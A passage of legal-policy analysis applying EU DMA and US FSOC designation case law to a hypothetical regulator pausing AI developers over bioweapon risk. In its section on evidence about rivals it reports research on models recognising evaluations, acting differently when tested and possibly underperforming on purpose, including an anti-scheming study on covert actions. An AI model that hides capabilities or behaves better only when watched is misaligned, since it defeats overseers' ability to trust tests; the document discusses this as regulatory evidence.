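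The judges did not find that businesses had left Marketplace. The Commission removed Marketplace from the list in April 2025, relying on further measures that Meta had introduced in December 2023 and January 2024. This suggests that the July limits alone had not driven the businesses away. Meta still had a reason to continue the case, because the DMA's rules for Marketplace had bound it from March 2024 until the Commission lifted the designation, and only an annulment could cancel the designation for that period.

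An AI regulator could easily make the same mistake. Suppose it treats a developer as dangerous if more than 1,000 customers can use a version of its model that lacks biological safeguards. Five weeks before the decision, the developer withdraws that version from all customers. The regulator may have good reason to think the danger remains, because the developer still has the model and a thief could steal it. But it would have to state that reason in the decision and support it with evidence about theft, rather than rely on last year's customer numbers.

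### Why Messenger stayed on the list

Meta argued that Messenger was only Facebook's chat function and so should not count as a separate service. The judges disagreed, because most people opened Messenger through its own mobile app and could use it with a deactivated Facebook account. Meta also sold businesses tools made specifically for Messenger. Meta's figures showed that most Messenger users also used Facebook, but the judges attributed this to Meta's choice to require a Facebook login.

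Meta then tried to rebut the presumption that Messenger was an important gateway between businesses and consumers. It said that Messenger carried no more than 5% of their communications in Europe, and that in 2020 they had 67 million conversations a day by email, compared with at most 5 million on Messenger. It also said that 73% of users had more than one messaging service.

These figures did not meet the "high degree of plausibility" that the General Court had required of ByteDance. Meta had calculated the 5% share with a method from competition law and had not explained why it was relevant to the presumption. The 73% figure came from a single year in Germany, and Meta had no data on how much time people spent on each service. Messenger also had far more than the required 10,000 business users, and the judges said the size of the margin counted against Meta.

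The Commission's own number was also rough, because it had estimated Messenger's business users for three years from one week of data from September 2020. Meta objected in court, but it had supplied the data itself and had offered nothing better. The judges accepted the figure as the best possible estimate.

The two halves of the judgment are consistent. The Commission could use a rough count of Messenger's business users because Meta held the records and the count was far above the threshold, but it could not rely on power sellers after Meta had shown that there were none left. In its summary of the case, the Court of Justice of the European Union wrote that the new limits led to "the disappearance of the criterion" that the Commission had used.

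Wolters Kluwer's *Take a big basket everyone looks small* notes that every company above the thresholds whose rebuttal persuaded the Commission to open a market investigation has so far avoided designation for the service concerned. These services were Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising services. Companies whose rebuttals failed at the first stage, including ByteDance and Meta over Messenger, were designated without an investigation. A developer facing a similar presumption would therefore have good reason to put most of its effort into its first submission.

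### Five App Stores and many model versions

A company can also try to stay below a threshold by counting its products separately. Apple runs five App Stores, for iPhones, iPads, watches, Macs and televisions. It told the Commission that each was a separate service and that only the iPhone store reached the DMA's thresholds. The Commission treated all five as one service.

In *Apple Inc. v European Commission* (2026), the EU General Court agreed with the Commission that Apple's app stores counted as one service. Under the DMA, services in the same category are distinct if users or businesses use them for different purposes. Apple had evidence that people used the stores at different rates, downloaded different types of app and saw different catalogues. The court held that these differences came from the devices, and that people used every store for the same purpose, to get apps from developers.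 It added that the Commission may consider all the relevant facts when it groups services, so that a company cannot avoid the law by how it presents them.

Apple pointed out that the Commission had treated its operating system for each device as a separate service. The judges said this followed from the DMA's definitions, which identify an operating system by the hardware or software it controls and an app store by the transactions it makes possible. The number of services therefore depends on how the law defines them, and a pause law would need its own rule for counting models.

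Developers usually produce several versions of a model from one expensive first round of training. Suppose a pause applies to training above 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for the first round, 2 × 10²⁵ to turn the result into a chat model, and 1 × 10²⁵ to improve it at programming. Each round is below the limit, but the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the developer would have a reason to describe the three results as separate models.

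The test of purpose that worked for app stores would not work well here. People use a chat model and a programming model for different things, but if both come from the same first round of training, both may contain the knowledge needed to make a pathogen. A pause law should probably group models by shared origin. The Commission took roughly this approach in its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models. It counts a model's life from the large first round of training and treats the developer's later work on it as part of the same model. Another company that modifies the model generally becomes responsible for the result only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

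Grouping versions together settles only the question of size. If the regulator tested the chat version with its safeguards on, the score does not show what the first version can do without them. The regulator would still need to explain why a result for one version applies to the other.

Apple also complained that the ruling would automatically cover any app store it opened in future, such as the one for its Vision Pro headset. The judges said the designation covered only the stores Apple had notified, and that the Commission can revisit a designation at any time if the facts change substantially. A regulator that listed particular models would face the same question of coverage each time a developer released a new one. If it named the developer instead, as a pause would probably require, the statute could extend the duty to later models.

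Apple lost its challenge over iMessage for a different reason. The Commission had classified iMessage as a type of service that the DMA covers but, after a market investigation, decided not to list it. *Digital services* (2026), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, explains that the classification alone had no binding legal effects, so Apple had nothing to challenge. Apple feared that others would later use the classification against it, but the judges said the Commission would have to assess the service afresh. By analogy, if an EU regulator published a list of developers it considered close to the danger level, they could not sue until it imposed a duty on them, but the regulator could not treat the list as settled proof when it ordered the pause.

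Apple said after the ruling that the DMA's mandate "goes beyond what is lawful and proportionate", according to the South China Morning Post's *Apple loses challenges against EU rules to curb Big Tech* (2026).

### How the EU AI Act uses computing power

Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have extra duties, including testing the models, reducing their risks, reporting incidents and protecting the models against theft. A model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers (developers that put models on the market) up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

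Under the EU AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, or of learning that it will. Training on this scale has to be planned well in advance, so a provider will often know before the model is finished. The Act's presumption that the model has high-impact capabilities can therefore apply before anyone can test it, which is what a pause regulator would need.

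The provider may submit its rebuttal with the notification, and the model stays in the class if the Commission is not persuaded. As under the DMA, the arguments must be "sufficiently substantiated", but the AI Act leaves out "manifestly", one of the two words behind the high standard in the ByteDance ruling. No EU court has settled whether the AI Act's test is easier to meet. A provider could argue that the legislators intended it to be. The Commission could answer that the AI Act is stricter in another way, because the provider must show that the model poses no systemic risk, while a company under the DMA only has to raise strong enough doubts to get an investigation.

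The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's panel of scientific experts. It must then consider criteria such as the model's size, training data, test results, autonomy and number of users. This lets the Commission regulate a model that is dangerous despite being trained with relatively little computation.

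A provider whose model was designated this way can ask for a reassessment, but only after six months and only with objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months to ask again. A six-month wait may be tolerable when the duties are testing and reporting, but it would be very long for a developer that had to stop work, particularly if a better test had cleared its model after a few weeks.

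By mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained above the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, many of which were no longer among the most advanced. The Commission can change the threshold or add other indicators, such as test results, without new legislation. The Act specifically mentions more efficient algorithms and hardware as reasons to do so.

A threshold can also miss capable models. Engineers usually estimate the number of operations used in training by multiplying six by the number of parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) and the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. This gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold. In January 2025,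 DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then one of the leading models, on several mathematics and programming tests.

### What a regulator could know about a rival

Training compute is probably the easiest fact to obtain about a rival, and it can be known before the model is available. It shows that the developer has the resources to build a very capable model, but not what the developer trained the model on or whether the model can do anything dangerous.

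If the developer does not disclose the figure, the regulator can estimate it from the number of chips, their speed, the length of training and the share of their capacity that the developer used. For example, if 40,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second run for 90 days, they perform about 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations at 30% of capacity and about 1.6 × 10²⁶ at 50%. With a threshold of 10²⁶, the designation would depend on a percentage that only the developer knows. The Messenger ruling suggests that an EU regulator could use its best estimate if the developer offered no better one, but Messenger was far above its threshold and this developer might not be.

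Tests of a rival's released models are more direct evidence. If a tester gets a model to produce a correct plan for a dangerous task, the model can produce such a plan at least under those conditions. The developer could object that the questions were too easy, that the answers were already on the internet, or that the testers used tools an ordinary attacker would not have. It could also say that making a weapon takes laboratory skills that no written test measures.

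A low score proves less than a high one, because the testers may not have known how to draw out the model's full ability. The model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use. Given one test record and one real-use record, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test record as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group.

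A model's test results can change if it recognises that it is being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the model misbehaved less when it recognised a test, so part of the improvement may have come from it recognising tests more often. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review backed by many governments, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. The o3 study measured conduct, not knowledge of biology, so it does not show that models hide dangerous skills, but it gives regulators a reason to be careful with reassuring results.

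If a regulator counted a high score as proof of danger but dismissed a low one because the model might have underperformed on purpose, no result could clear the developer. A judge would be right to ask for evidence about the particular model, such as a score that rose when the regulator removed the signs of a test, or written reasoning in which the model mentioned being tested.

Even a developer with full access to its model may be unable to establish how dangerous it is. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards without having established that the model had passed the danger level they were designed for. In one of its trials, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, some with the model and others with only the internet. Those with the model scored about two and a half times as high, but the groups were small. Anthropic concluded that it could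 no longer rule out the danger. That uncertainty is a good reason for a company to take precautions voluntarily, but under company-by-company proof, a regulator would need a statute that let it act on the same uncertainty.

Incident reports show the regulator what has happened outside the laboratory. A confirmed case in which a model helped someone grow a dangerous pathogen would be very strong evidence against its developer. Most reports will be weaker, because an attempt at misuse can show what the user wanted without showing that the model could provide it. Totals can also mislead because they ignore the number of users. If one developer reports 12 serious incidents among 300 million users and another reports three among 5 million, the first has four times as many incidents, but the second has 15 times as many per user. A developer that looks hard for misuse will also find more of it than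 one that does not look, so its lawyers could fairly argue that the regulator was punishing it for being careful.

The regulator will also have the results of the developer that crossed the danger level first. These show that current methods can produce the ability, and they may show how much training it took. They are not direct evidence about a rival's model, which may have been trained on different data or without biology. The rival could also argue that the first developer has an interest in the outcome, since a pause on its competitors would protect its lead. The regulator should therefore have someone independent repeat the tests.

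EU judges would not let the regulator designate a second AI developer simply because it had designated the first. In the Meta case, the EU General Court repeated that the Commission must assess each company individually and that its decisions about other companies do not bind it. Meta lost on that point because it wanted the same treatment as competitors whose services had not been designated. An AI developer could use the same rule to challenge a designation that relied on a rival's.

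### Three developers

Suppose a pause law covers any developer whose model "could enable" a mass-casualty attack. The regulator tests for this with 200 questions and treats a score of 60% as the danger level. The law also presumes that a developer is covered if it has used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. These figures are invented.

| Developer | Training compute | Score on the test |
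|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 10²⁶ operations | 63% (126 correct answers) |
| B | 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations | No result |
| C | 5 × 10²⁵ operations | 58% (116 correct answers) |

A has reported its result, and the regulator has accepted it. The question is whether the pause also binds B and C.

Under the MetLife standard, the regulator cannot name B just because it used nearly as much computing power as A. That figure is accurate, but it would be the same whether B had built a model with expert knowledge of biology or a weather model. Judge Collyer rejected FSOC's totals for much the same reason, because they were not a projection of losses.

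The regulator could turn the figure into a prediction. Suppose it has results for ten earlier models trained on general text with between 2 and 6 × 10²⁶ operations, and seven of them reached 60%. If it also checked that B had trained on similar material, it could say that B's model will probably reach 60% too. With only ten models, the true share could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. But the legal standard is "could", and American judges give agencies considerable latitude when the data are thin. The designation would probably survive if the regulator had explained this reasoning in its decision. It would be less secure if the regulator had the power to make B take the test and had not used it.

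Under the ByteDance standard, developer B is on the list from the start. It has used more than three times the computing power that triggers the presumption, and without a test result it has little evidence to rebut that presumption. Arguing that nobody has shown its model to be dangerous would not help, because B bears the burden of proof.

B could test its model. A score of 31% would give it a strong rebuttal if it let independent experts confirm that the score reflected the model's full ability. A legal presumption of danger therefore gives B a strong reason to test the model and publish the score, whereas if the regulator has to prove the danger, B is better off not testing, or at least not disclosing the result.

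C, by contrast, has only half the computing power that triggers the presumption, so a regulator applying a law like the DMA would have to prove its case in a fuller, slower investigation before naming C. Under the DMA, the Commission aims to finish such an investigation within 12 months when a company is below the thresholds, compared with five months when a company above them has offered a strong rebuttal. If C's model scored 46% three months ago, it has been improving by four points a month and at that rate would reach 60% in about two weeks.

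The MetLife standard suits the regulator much better here, because the regulator has evidence about C's own model. C was only four correct answers short of the danger level. If the 200 questions are a fair sample of the subject, the margin of error is about seven points either way, so C's true level could be between 51% and 65%. Chance could easily produce the difference between A and C. The regulator could use the score and C's recent progress to predict that C would cross the level within weeks.

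C would reply that 58% is below the 60% threshold the regulator chose. It would also argue that two scores are weak evidence of a trend and that, given the margin of error, its model could be safer than it looks. The first argument is the most dangerous for the regulator. If the published criteria covered only developers that had reached 60%, naming C would depart from them, and the regulator would have to say so and give reasons. If the criteria also covered developers about to reach 60%, the regulator would probably win.

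A law could cover both developers by adding a presumption based on test scores to the one based on computing power. It might presume that any developer whose model scored 55% or more was covered. C would then have to show that its model was not dangerous, and pointing to the margin of error would not be enough, because that would raise only a doubt. But a presumption based on scores alone would penalise C for taking the test and would not cover B, which had not taken it. So the regulator would also need the power to order a test, and the law would need to presume that a developer that refused had a dangerous model.

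## Whether the regulator must weigh what a pause costs

A regulator with good evidence that a developer is dangerous may still lose in court if it ignored what stopping the developer would cost. FSOC lost to MetLife partly because it refused to consider the cost of designation, which Judge Collyer treated as a ground for rescission separate from FSOC's departures from the Guidance. ByteDance also complained about cost, but the EU's General Court allowed the Commission to disregard the complaint.

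The two cases conflict more directly on whether a regulator must weigh costs than on any other point. This question matters more for a pause because a pause would stop the most valuable part of a developer's business.

### The word "appropriate"

Collyer's reasoning began with *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), a Supreme Court case about power plants. The Clean Air Act required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate the plants' hazardous emissions, such as mercury, if it found regulation "appropriate and necessary". The EPA estimated that its rule would cost $9.6 billion a year, but said that cost was irrelevant to the decision to regulate. The Court ruled against the agency, five to four. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that "appropriate" naturally covers all the relevant factors, including cost, and that no regulation is appropriate "if it does significantly more harm than good".

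The ruling came after MetLife and FSOC had filed their main briefs. Eugene Scalia, MetLife's lawyer and the justice's son, relied on it in a reply brief two weeks later, according to Truthout's *Scalia's Dead Hand Grips Systemic Risk Regulators*.

Section 113 of Dodd-Frank also uses the word "appropriate". After listing ten factors, Congress told FSOC to consider "any other risk-related factors" that it "deems appropriate". FSOC had written in its decision that no law required it to compare the costs and benefits of designating MetLife. In court, it argued that Congress had deliberately left this comparison out of section 113, since other parts of Dodd-Frank expressly require one, for example before regulators issue consumer-protection rules. Judge Collyer replied that the Supreme Court had rejected the same inference in *Michigan*.

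FSOC's better argument was that the cost of designation to a company is not "risk-related", because it has nothing to do with whether the company's distress would harm the financial system. But FSOC had said in its Guidance that some of the statutory factors measure how vulnerable a company is to distress, so Collyer concluded that "risk" must include the risk that the company becomes distressed. MetLife had claimed that designation would cost it billions of dollars and could therefore make it more likely to fail, and FSOC had never responded to that claim.

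MetLife's claim is easier to accept for some costs than for others. Money spent on lawyers and compliance staff leaves an insurer with less to pay claims. Designation also brings capital requirements, which reduce shareholders' returns but normally make an insurer safer. Collyer did not separate these costs or test MetLife's figure. She held only that FSOC could not know whether designation did more harm than good if it refused to consider the costs.

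### Why the cost could not wait

FSOC also argued that it was too early to consider cost. The Federal Reserve had not yet written the standards that MetLife would have to follow, so nobody knew what they would cost. This was a reasonable practical point, since the standards for GE Capital, another designated company, did not appear until July 2015, two years after its designation.

Collyer rejected the argument with a passage from *Michigan*. The dissenting justices had said that the EPA considered cost later, when it set the emission limits. The majority replied that it could not uphold the decision for a reason the EPA had not given at the time. The EPA had called cost irrelevant and had not said it would consider it later. FSOC had made the same mistake. A regulator would be in a better position if it stated in the designation that it would consider cost later and explained why that would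 be soon enough. Neither ruling decided whether that would be lawful.

### How much weighing the ruling requires

Lawyers disagreed about what FSOC would have to do next time. *Risk is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2016), a note to clients from the law firm Hughes Hubbard, read the ruling broadly, as requiring FSOC to consider whether the costs to the company outweigh the benefits of regulating it. On that reading, a company that can show they do might escape designation. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2016) argued that FSOC need only consider whether designation would itself create a risk for MetLife or the markets, which it called "a far lower standard".

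Collyer's reasoning fits the narrower reading better. She treated cost as a "risk-related" factor only because it might make MetLife more likely to fail. But she also wrote that cost must be balanced against benefit, and a later court could read that sentence literally. Even on the broad reading, FSOC would not have needed to put a dollar value on every cost and benefit. The Supreme Court said in *Michigan* that it was not requiring a formal cost-benefit analysis, and it left the EPA to decide how to account for cost.

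### The case against the cost holding

In *Brief of Professors of Administrative Law and Financial Regulation as Amici Curiae*, Barr, Metzger and Jackson (2016) argued that Collyer had taken one word out of context. *Michigan* concerned a general instruction to study a problem and regulate if that was "appropriate and necessary". Section 113's ten factors all concern risk, and the word "appropriate" appears only after them, where Congress let FSOC decide which other "risk-related" factors to add. According to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *Corporate Accountability*, members of Congress who supported FSOC, including Dodd-Frank's principal authors, also said that nothing in the law requires FSOC to consider the company's costs.

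Other critics objected to *Michigan* itself. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Mercury, MetLife, and Mountaintop Removal* accuses Justice Scalia of inventing a "dice-loading, anti-regulatory" rule for reading statutes, which lower courts then applied far outside the Clean Air Act. A Cato Institute article defends Collyer's ruling, arguing that cost is an important aspect of any problem.

The professors have the better argument about the text. If "appropriate" always required an agency to weigh cost, the words "risk-related" would add very little to section 113. But their argument does not fully answer MetLife. A claim that designation could make an insurer more likely to fail is a claim about risk, whatever "appropriate" means, and an agency that ignores an important aspect of the problem can lose under *State Farm* even if *Michigan* does not apply.

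Barr and colleagues also doubted that FSOC could measure the cost. FSOC would have to predict how the Federal Reserve's rules would change over time, how the company and the markets would adapt, and how regulators would then respond. Even scholars who wanted better methods admitted that such methods did not yet exist. If FSOC had to wait for a reliable estimate, a dangerous company could stay unsupervised for years.

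The EPA's response to *Michigan* suggests that a rougher approach can work. In April 2016 it compared the cost of the mercury rule with the power industry's sales, its capital spending and the price of electricity, and concluded that the industry could bear it. The rule stayed in force meanwhile because the appeals court had sent it back to the EPA without cancelling it. Section 113 did not give Collyer the option of sending a designation back while leaving it in force.

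### How courts have used *Michigan* since

The *Harvard Law Review* comment *Michigan v. EPA* groups that case with three other recent Supreme Court rulings on whether agencies may or must consider cost. In *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001), the Court held that the EPA may not consider cost when it sets air-quality standards, because the Clean Air Act requires standards "requisite to protect the public health". In two other cases, the Court let agencies choose whether to consider cost. *Michigan* was the only one of the four in which it required them to do so.

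Lower courts have continued to follow the wording of each statute. In 2016, the D.C. Circuit cited *Michigan* when it let the aviation regulator rely on cost to exempt cargo airlines from new rules on pilots' rest. The same year, the court upheld the EPA's decision to stop a mountaintop coal mine from dumping waste in streams. The mining company said the EPA had ignored its costs, but the majority held that the company had not properly raised the point. Judge Brett Kavanaugh, now on the Supreme Court, dissented and would have required the EPA to consider those costs. In 2019, the D.C. Circuit followed *Whitman* and refused to make the EPA consider the wider economic effects of its ozone standards.

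In 2023 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court in New Orleans, went further and struck down a rule that required charter fishing boats to carry tracking devices, partly because the government had not rationally compared the rule's costs with its small benefits. The fisheries law allowed only "necessary and appropriate" measures.

None of these rulings created a general duty to weigh cost. In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court cited *Michigan* as an example of how a word such as "appropriate" leaves an agency some flexibility. A court reviewing a pause would therefore probably start with the wording of the pause law. If Congress told the regulator to name developers where "appropriate", the regulator would have to consider cost. If Congress told it to name every developer whose model "could enable" a mass-casualty attack, *Whitman* would support leaving financial cost out.

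### ByteDance's complaint about cost

ByteDance argued in a separate part of its notification, headed "Designation contrary to the DMA's policy intent", that designation would impose significant compliance costs on a challenger and make it harder for TikTok to enter new markets. The Commission refused to consider this argument because it did not relate directly to any of the three presumptions. The General Court agreed in *Bytedance v Commission* (2024), describing the argument as a general assertion about the aims of the DMA.

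This reasoning is closer to Collyer's than the results suggest. She also required a link between the cost and the legal test, and found one in MetLife's claim that the cost could make the company more likely to fail. ByteDance offered no such link. The cost of complying with the DMA does not show that TikTok has fewer users or that businesses need it less.

The General Court probably took this approach because the legislators had already made the trade-off when they chose the thresholds and wrote the duties that follow from them. They had compliance costs in mind, since one of their reasons for a single EU law was that different national rules would be more expensive to follow. If every company above the thresholds could reopen that choice by showing that the duties were expensive for it, the presumption would save the Commission little time. The court did not say, however, that EU regulators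 can always ignore cost.

### Where EU law takes cost into account

Under EU law's general principle of proportionality, a measure must be suitable for its aim, go no further than necessary, and not cause harm out of proportion to the aim. ByteDance mentioned the principle to the Commission, but only to argue that the Commission should have opened a market investigation. It did not ask the court to rule that the DMA's duties were disproportionate.

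The DMA also applies the principle after designation. When the Commission specifies how a gatekeeper must carry out certain duties, its measures must be proportionate to that company's circumstances. The Commission can suspend a duty if compliance would endanger the viability of the gatekeeper's EU business because of exceptional events outside its control. If a company is not yet entrenched but soon will be, the Commission may impose only the duties that are "appropriate and necessary" to stop it from becoming entrenched by unfair means.

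A company can also argue that the legislation itself is disproportionate, but EU courts give legislators wide latitude. In 1990, the Court of Justice upheld a ban on using certain hormones in livestock, even though the ban caused some traders heavy losses.

A 2002 case about antibiotics resembles a pause more closely than the TikTok or MetLife cases do. The EU had withdrawn its approval of virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed, because resistant bacteria might spread to people. Pfizer was the only company that made it. The EU's own scientific committee had found no immediate risk, but the court now called the General Court upheld the ban. It accepted that the authorities could act before the danger was certain, but not on a purely hypothetical danger. It also described cost-benefit analysis as a form of the proportionality principle in risk-management cases. An EU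 court would probably apply that reasoning to a pause, and would expect the Commission or the legislators to have weighed its costs and benefits to some extent.

### Why a pause leaves less to adjust later

Both the DMA and Dodd-Frank leave some of the cost to be decided after designation, so a regulator can argue, with some justification, that a company should object to those costs then.

A pause regulator could not say this if a developer's only duty was to stop. The largest cost would begin on the day the pause took effect, and a developer that lost customers or researchers might not get them back. A court would have more reason to check whether the regulator weighed the costs when it designated the developer, or whether legislators had weighed them when they wrote the statute.

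A legislature could reduce the problem by letting the regulator adjust the terms of a pause. The regulator might stop only new training runs and let the developer keep serving existing models, or exempt research on safeguards, or set an end date that it must justify extending. It could then name the developer quickly and settle those terms within a few weeks, when it had better information about the cost.

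### When pausing one developer increases the risk

A developer could also adapt MetLife's argument that regulation meant to make it safer would make it more dangerous. A careful developer would argue that pausing it alone would send its customers and researchers to less careful rivals. Those rivals would then have more money to train their next models, while the careful developer's work on safeguards slowed.

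Suppose a careful developer's work carries a 1% chance of a disaster this year and a rival's carries 3%, so the total is about 4%. Pausing the careful developer removes its 1%, but if the rival then expands so quickly that its risk rises to 5%, the pause has increased the total from about 4% to 5%.

This argument would probably still apply under a statute that excluded financial cost, because it concerns the danger the pause is meant to reduce. *Michigan* also supports it. The government conceded in that case that it would call a regulation appropriate even if the equipment for removing emissions harmed people's health more than the emissions did, and the Court used that concession to show what was wrong with the EPA's position.

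The developer would still need evidence, because any developer can claim to be the careful one, and a rival that no longer has to keep up with the leader might slow down. Useful evidence would include independent tests of both companies' safeguards and records of where customers went during earlier outages or price rises. The regulator could also respond by pausing the rival, if it had the evidence to name that company.

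### Weighing a large harm with an uncertain probability

A regulator can weigh the cost of a pause without knowing exactly how likely a disaster is. Take an invented example in which it is considering a six-month pause on a developer whose model might help someone carry out a biological attack that kills 10,000 people. US agencies commonly value preventing one death at about $13 million, so preventing 10,000 deaths would be worth $130 billion. Adding $70 billion for economic damage, also an invented figure, brings the total to $200 billion.

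The developer says the pause would cost it $9 billion. The regulator accepts this but finds that $5 billion of the business would go to competitors that could serve the same customers about as well. The other $4 billion is a loss to society, from idle data centres and medical and engineering work that customers could not do elsewhere. The regulator should report both the $9 billion and the $4 billion, because a court following the MetLife ruling might ask about the cost to the company.

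Experts put the chance of an attack if there is no pause at 1%, 5% or 15%. The regulator estimates that a pause would remove 60% of this risk, because the developer would use the time to build better safeguards. But it also expects some users to move to a less careful rival, which would add half a percentage point to the risk.

| Chance of an attack without a pause | Net reduction from the pause | Value of the harm avoided | Compared with the $4 billion cost |
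|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 percentage points | $0.2 billion | $3.8 billion less |
| 5% | 2.5 percentage points | $5 billion | $1 billion more |
| 15% | 8.5 percentage points | $17 billion | $13 billion more |

The pause is worth its cost if the chance of an attack is above about 4.2%. The regulator therefore has to explain why it thinks the chance is above that threshold, but does not have to prove that it is exactly 5%. The threshold question is much easier for experts to discuss and for a judge to follow.

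The regulator could also weight each estimate by how likely it thinks it is. If it considers all three equally likely, the average benefit is $7.4 billion and the pause is clearly justified. If it gives the lowest estimate a 60% weight, the middle one 30% and the highest 10%, the average falls to about $3.3 billion, which is less than the pause would cost. The developer's lawyers would concentrate on these weights. An American judge would probably accept either set if the regulator had explained its choice, but would probably reject a decision that mentioned only the 15% estimate.

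The regulator would also have to consider a shorter pause. Suppose three months would cost $2 billion, remove 40% of the risk and send half as many users to the rival. At the middle estimate, the shorter pause would avoid $3.5 billion of harm, for a net benefit of $1.5 billion, compared with $1 billion for six months. An EU court would ask why the regulator had not chosen the less burdensome option. The regulator might reply that the longer pause has the larger net benefit if the true risk is near 15%, or that three months is too short to test the new safeguards.

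The size of the assumed disaster can matter more than any of this. If the attack could kill a million people, the deaths alone would be valued at $13 trillion, and the pause would be worth its cost even at the lowest estimate. A regulator could justify almost any pause by assuming a large enough disaster, so a court would have good reason to ask for evidence that this model could help cause one on that scale, such as test results on pathogens that spread easily from person to person.

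## What hearing a developer is owed, and how fast a designation can bind

A regulator needs time to test a developer's claims and weigh the cost of a pause, and the developer needs time to respond. FSOC took 17 months to designate MetLife, and the Commission took nine weeks to designate ByteDance. If a rival were two months from a dangerous ability, FSOC's pace would be far too slow and the Commission's slightly too slow. Neither designation changed the company's business much on the day it was made, but designating a developer for a pause would have to change its business that day.

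### The two timetables

| Step | MetLife | ByteDance |
|---|---|---|
| Formal process begins | 16 July 2013 | 3 July 2023 |
| Regulator gives its provisional view | 4 September 2014 | 26 July 2023 |
| Company responds | Hearing on 3 November 2014 | Letter of 2 August 2023 |
| Regulator designates the company | 18 December 2014 | 5 September 2023 |
| Main duties begin | The Federal Reserve had not yet written them | March 2024 |
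| First court ruling | 30 March 2016, for MetLife | 17 July 2024, for the Commission |

FSOC worked in three stages. In Stage 1 it applied numerical thresholds to a broad group of companies, using information it could get without asking them. In Stage 2 it looked more closely at the companies that remained and consulted their regulators. MetLife learned that it was under review only when it reached Stage 3, the in-depth evaluation. Over the following year, as Collyer recounted, MetLife's representatives met FSOC's staff 12 times and the company submitted more than 21,000 pages. Under FSOC's later guidance, the process has two stages, and FSOC notifies the company that it is under review during the first.

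FSOC voted to propose designating MetLife 415 days after first contacting the company. Once FSOC proposes a designation, section 113(e) of Dodd-Frank gives the company 30 days to request a hearing. FSOC must hold the hearing within another 30 days and decide within 60 days after that. This stage can take up to about 120 days, and it took 105 for MetLife. The hearing process explains little of the 17 months between first contact and the final decision, because FSOC spent most of that time deciding whether to propose a designation.

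Section 113 guarantees only a modest hearing. The company can submit written material, but FSOC alone decides whether to allow oral testimony and argument. MetLife could file more material before and after its hearing. It later argued in court that FSOC had violated due process by withholding part of its record, a claim Collyer did not need to decide.

The DMA's timetable is much shorter. Once the Commission has a complete notification from a company that meets the quantitative thresholds, it has 45 working days, or nine weeks, to designate the company. ByteDance had one week to reply to the Commission's preliminary views. But the nine weeks exclude preparation. ByteDance and the Commission met at least four times before ByteDance submitted its notification, and the designation came almost nine months after the first meeting, on 15 December 2022.

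### The claim that ByteDance had no chance to answer

Article 34 of the DMA requires the Commission to send a company its preliminary findings and hear its response before taking certain decisions, including fines and decisions that follow a market investigation. The requirement does not cover designations in which the Commission rejects the company's rebuttal without a market investigation, as it did when it designated ByteDance.

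The General Court held that ByteDance had a right to be heard. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, an EU institution must let a person or company comment before it takes an individual decision against them, even if the law it is applying does not mention a hearing. The Commission had mostly given ByteDance that chance through letters and meetings, but ByteDance said it had been unable to comment on four points.

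Two of the complaints failed on the facts. ByteDance said it had no chance to discuss whether the Commission could exclude evidence that contained no figures, but its minutes of a meeting on 17 August showed that the two sides had discussed this. The second complaint concerned TikTok's size relative to Facebook and Instagram, which the preliminary views had covered.

On the third point, the judges held that the Commission had infringed ByteDance's right to be heard. The two sides had discussed what followed from ByteDance's lack of an ecosystem, but the Commission's decision stated that ByteDance did have one. The Commission had never told the company that it believed this.

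The judges still upheld the designation. To have a decision annulled for a breach of this kind, the company must show that it could have defended itself better without it and that a different decision "cannot be totally ruled out". It does not have to show that it would have won. But the Commission's other reasons had assumed, in ByteDance's favour, that it had no ecosystem, and the judges had already found those reasons sufficient. The breach, like the Commission's error over turnover, therefore did not change the outcome.

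The fourth complaint concerned the Commission's finding that people spend more time on TikTok than on other social networks. The Commission had taken this from two online articles and admitted that it had not asked ByteDance about it. The judges noted that the Commission had introduced the point with "moreover" and treated it as an extra reason. ByteDance also never disputed the finding in court, arguing only that time spent watching videos was the wrong measure for a social network.

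A company that alleges an unfair process should therefore tell the court exactly what it would have said if the regulator had asked. For an AI developer, the importance of a missing hearing would depend on whether the designation relied on the finding the developer had no chance to answer. A regulator might name a developer because its model failed a capability evaluation, and add that the developer's security is poor without ever having raised security with it. If the failed evaluation is enough under the statute, an EU court would probably uphold the decision. If the model is dangerous only when someone steals it, the security finding is essential, and the developer could show that its security audits might have changed the result.

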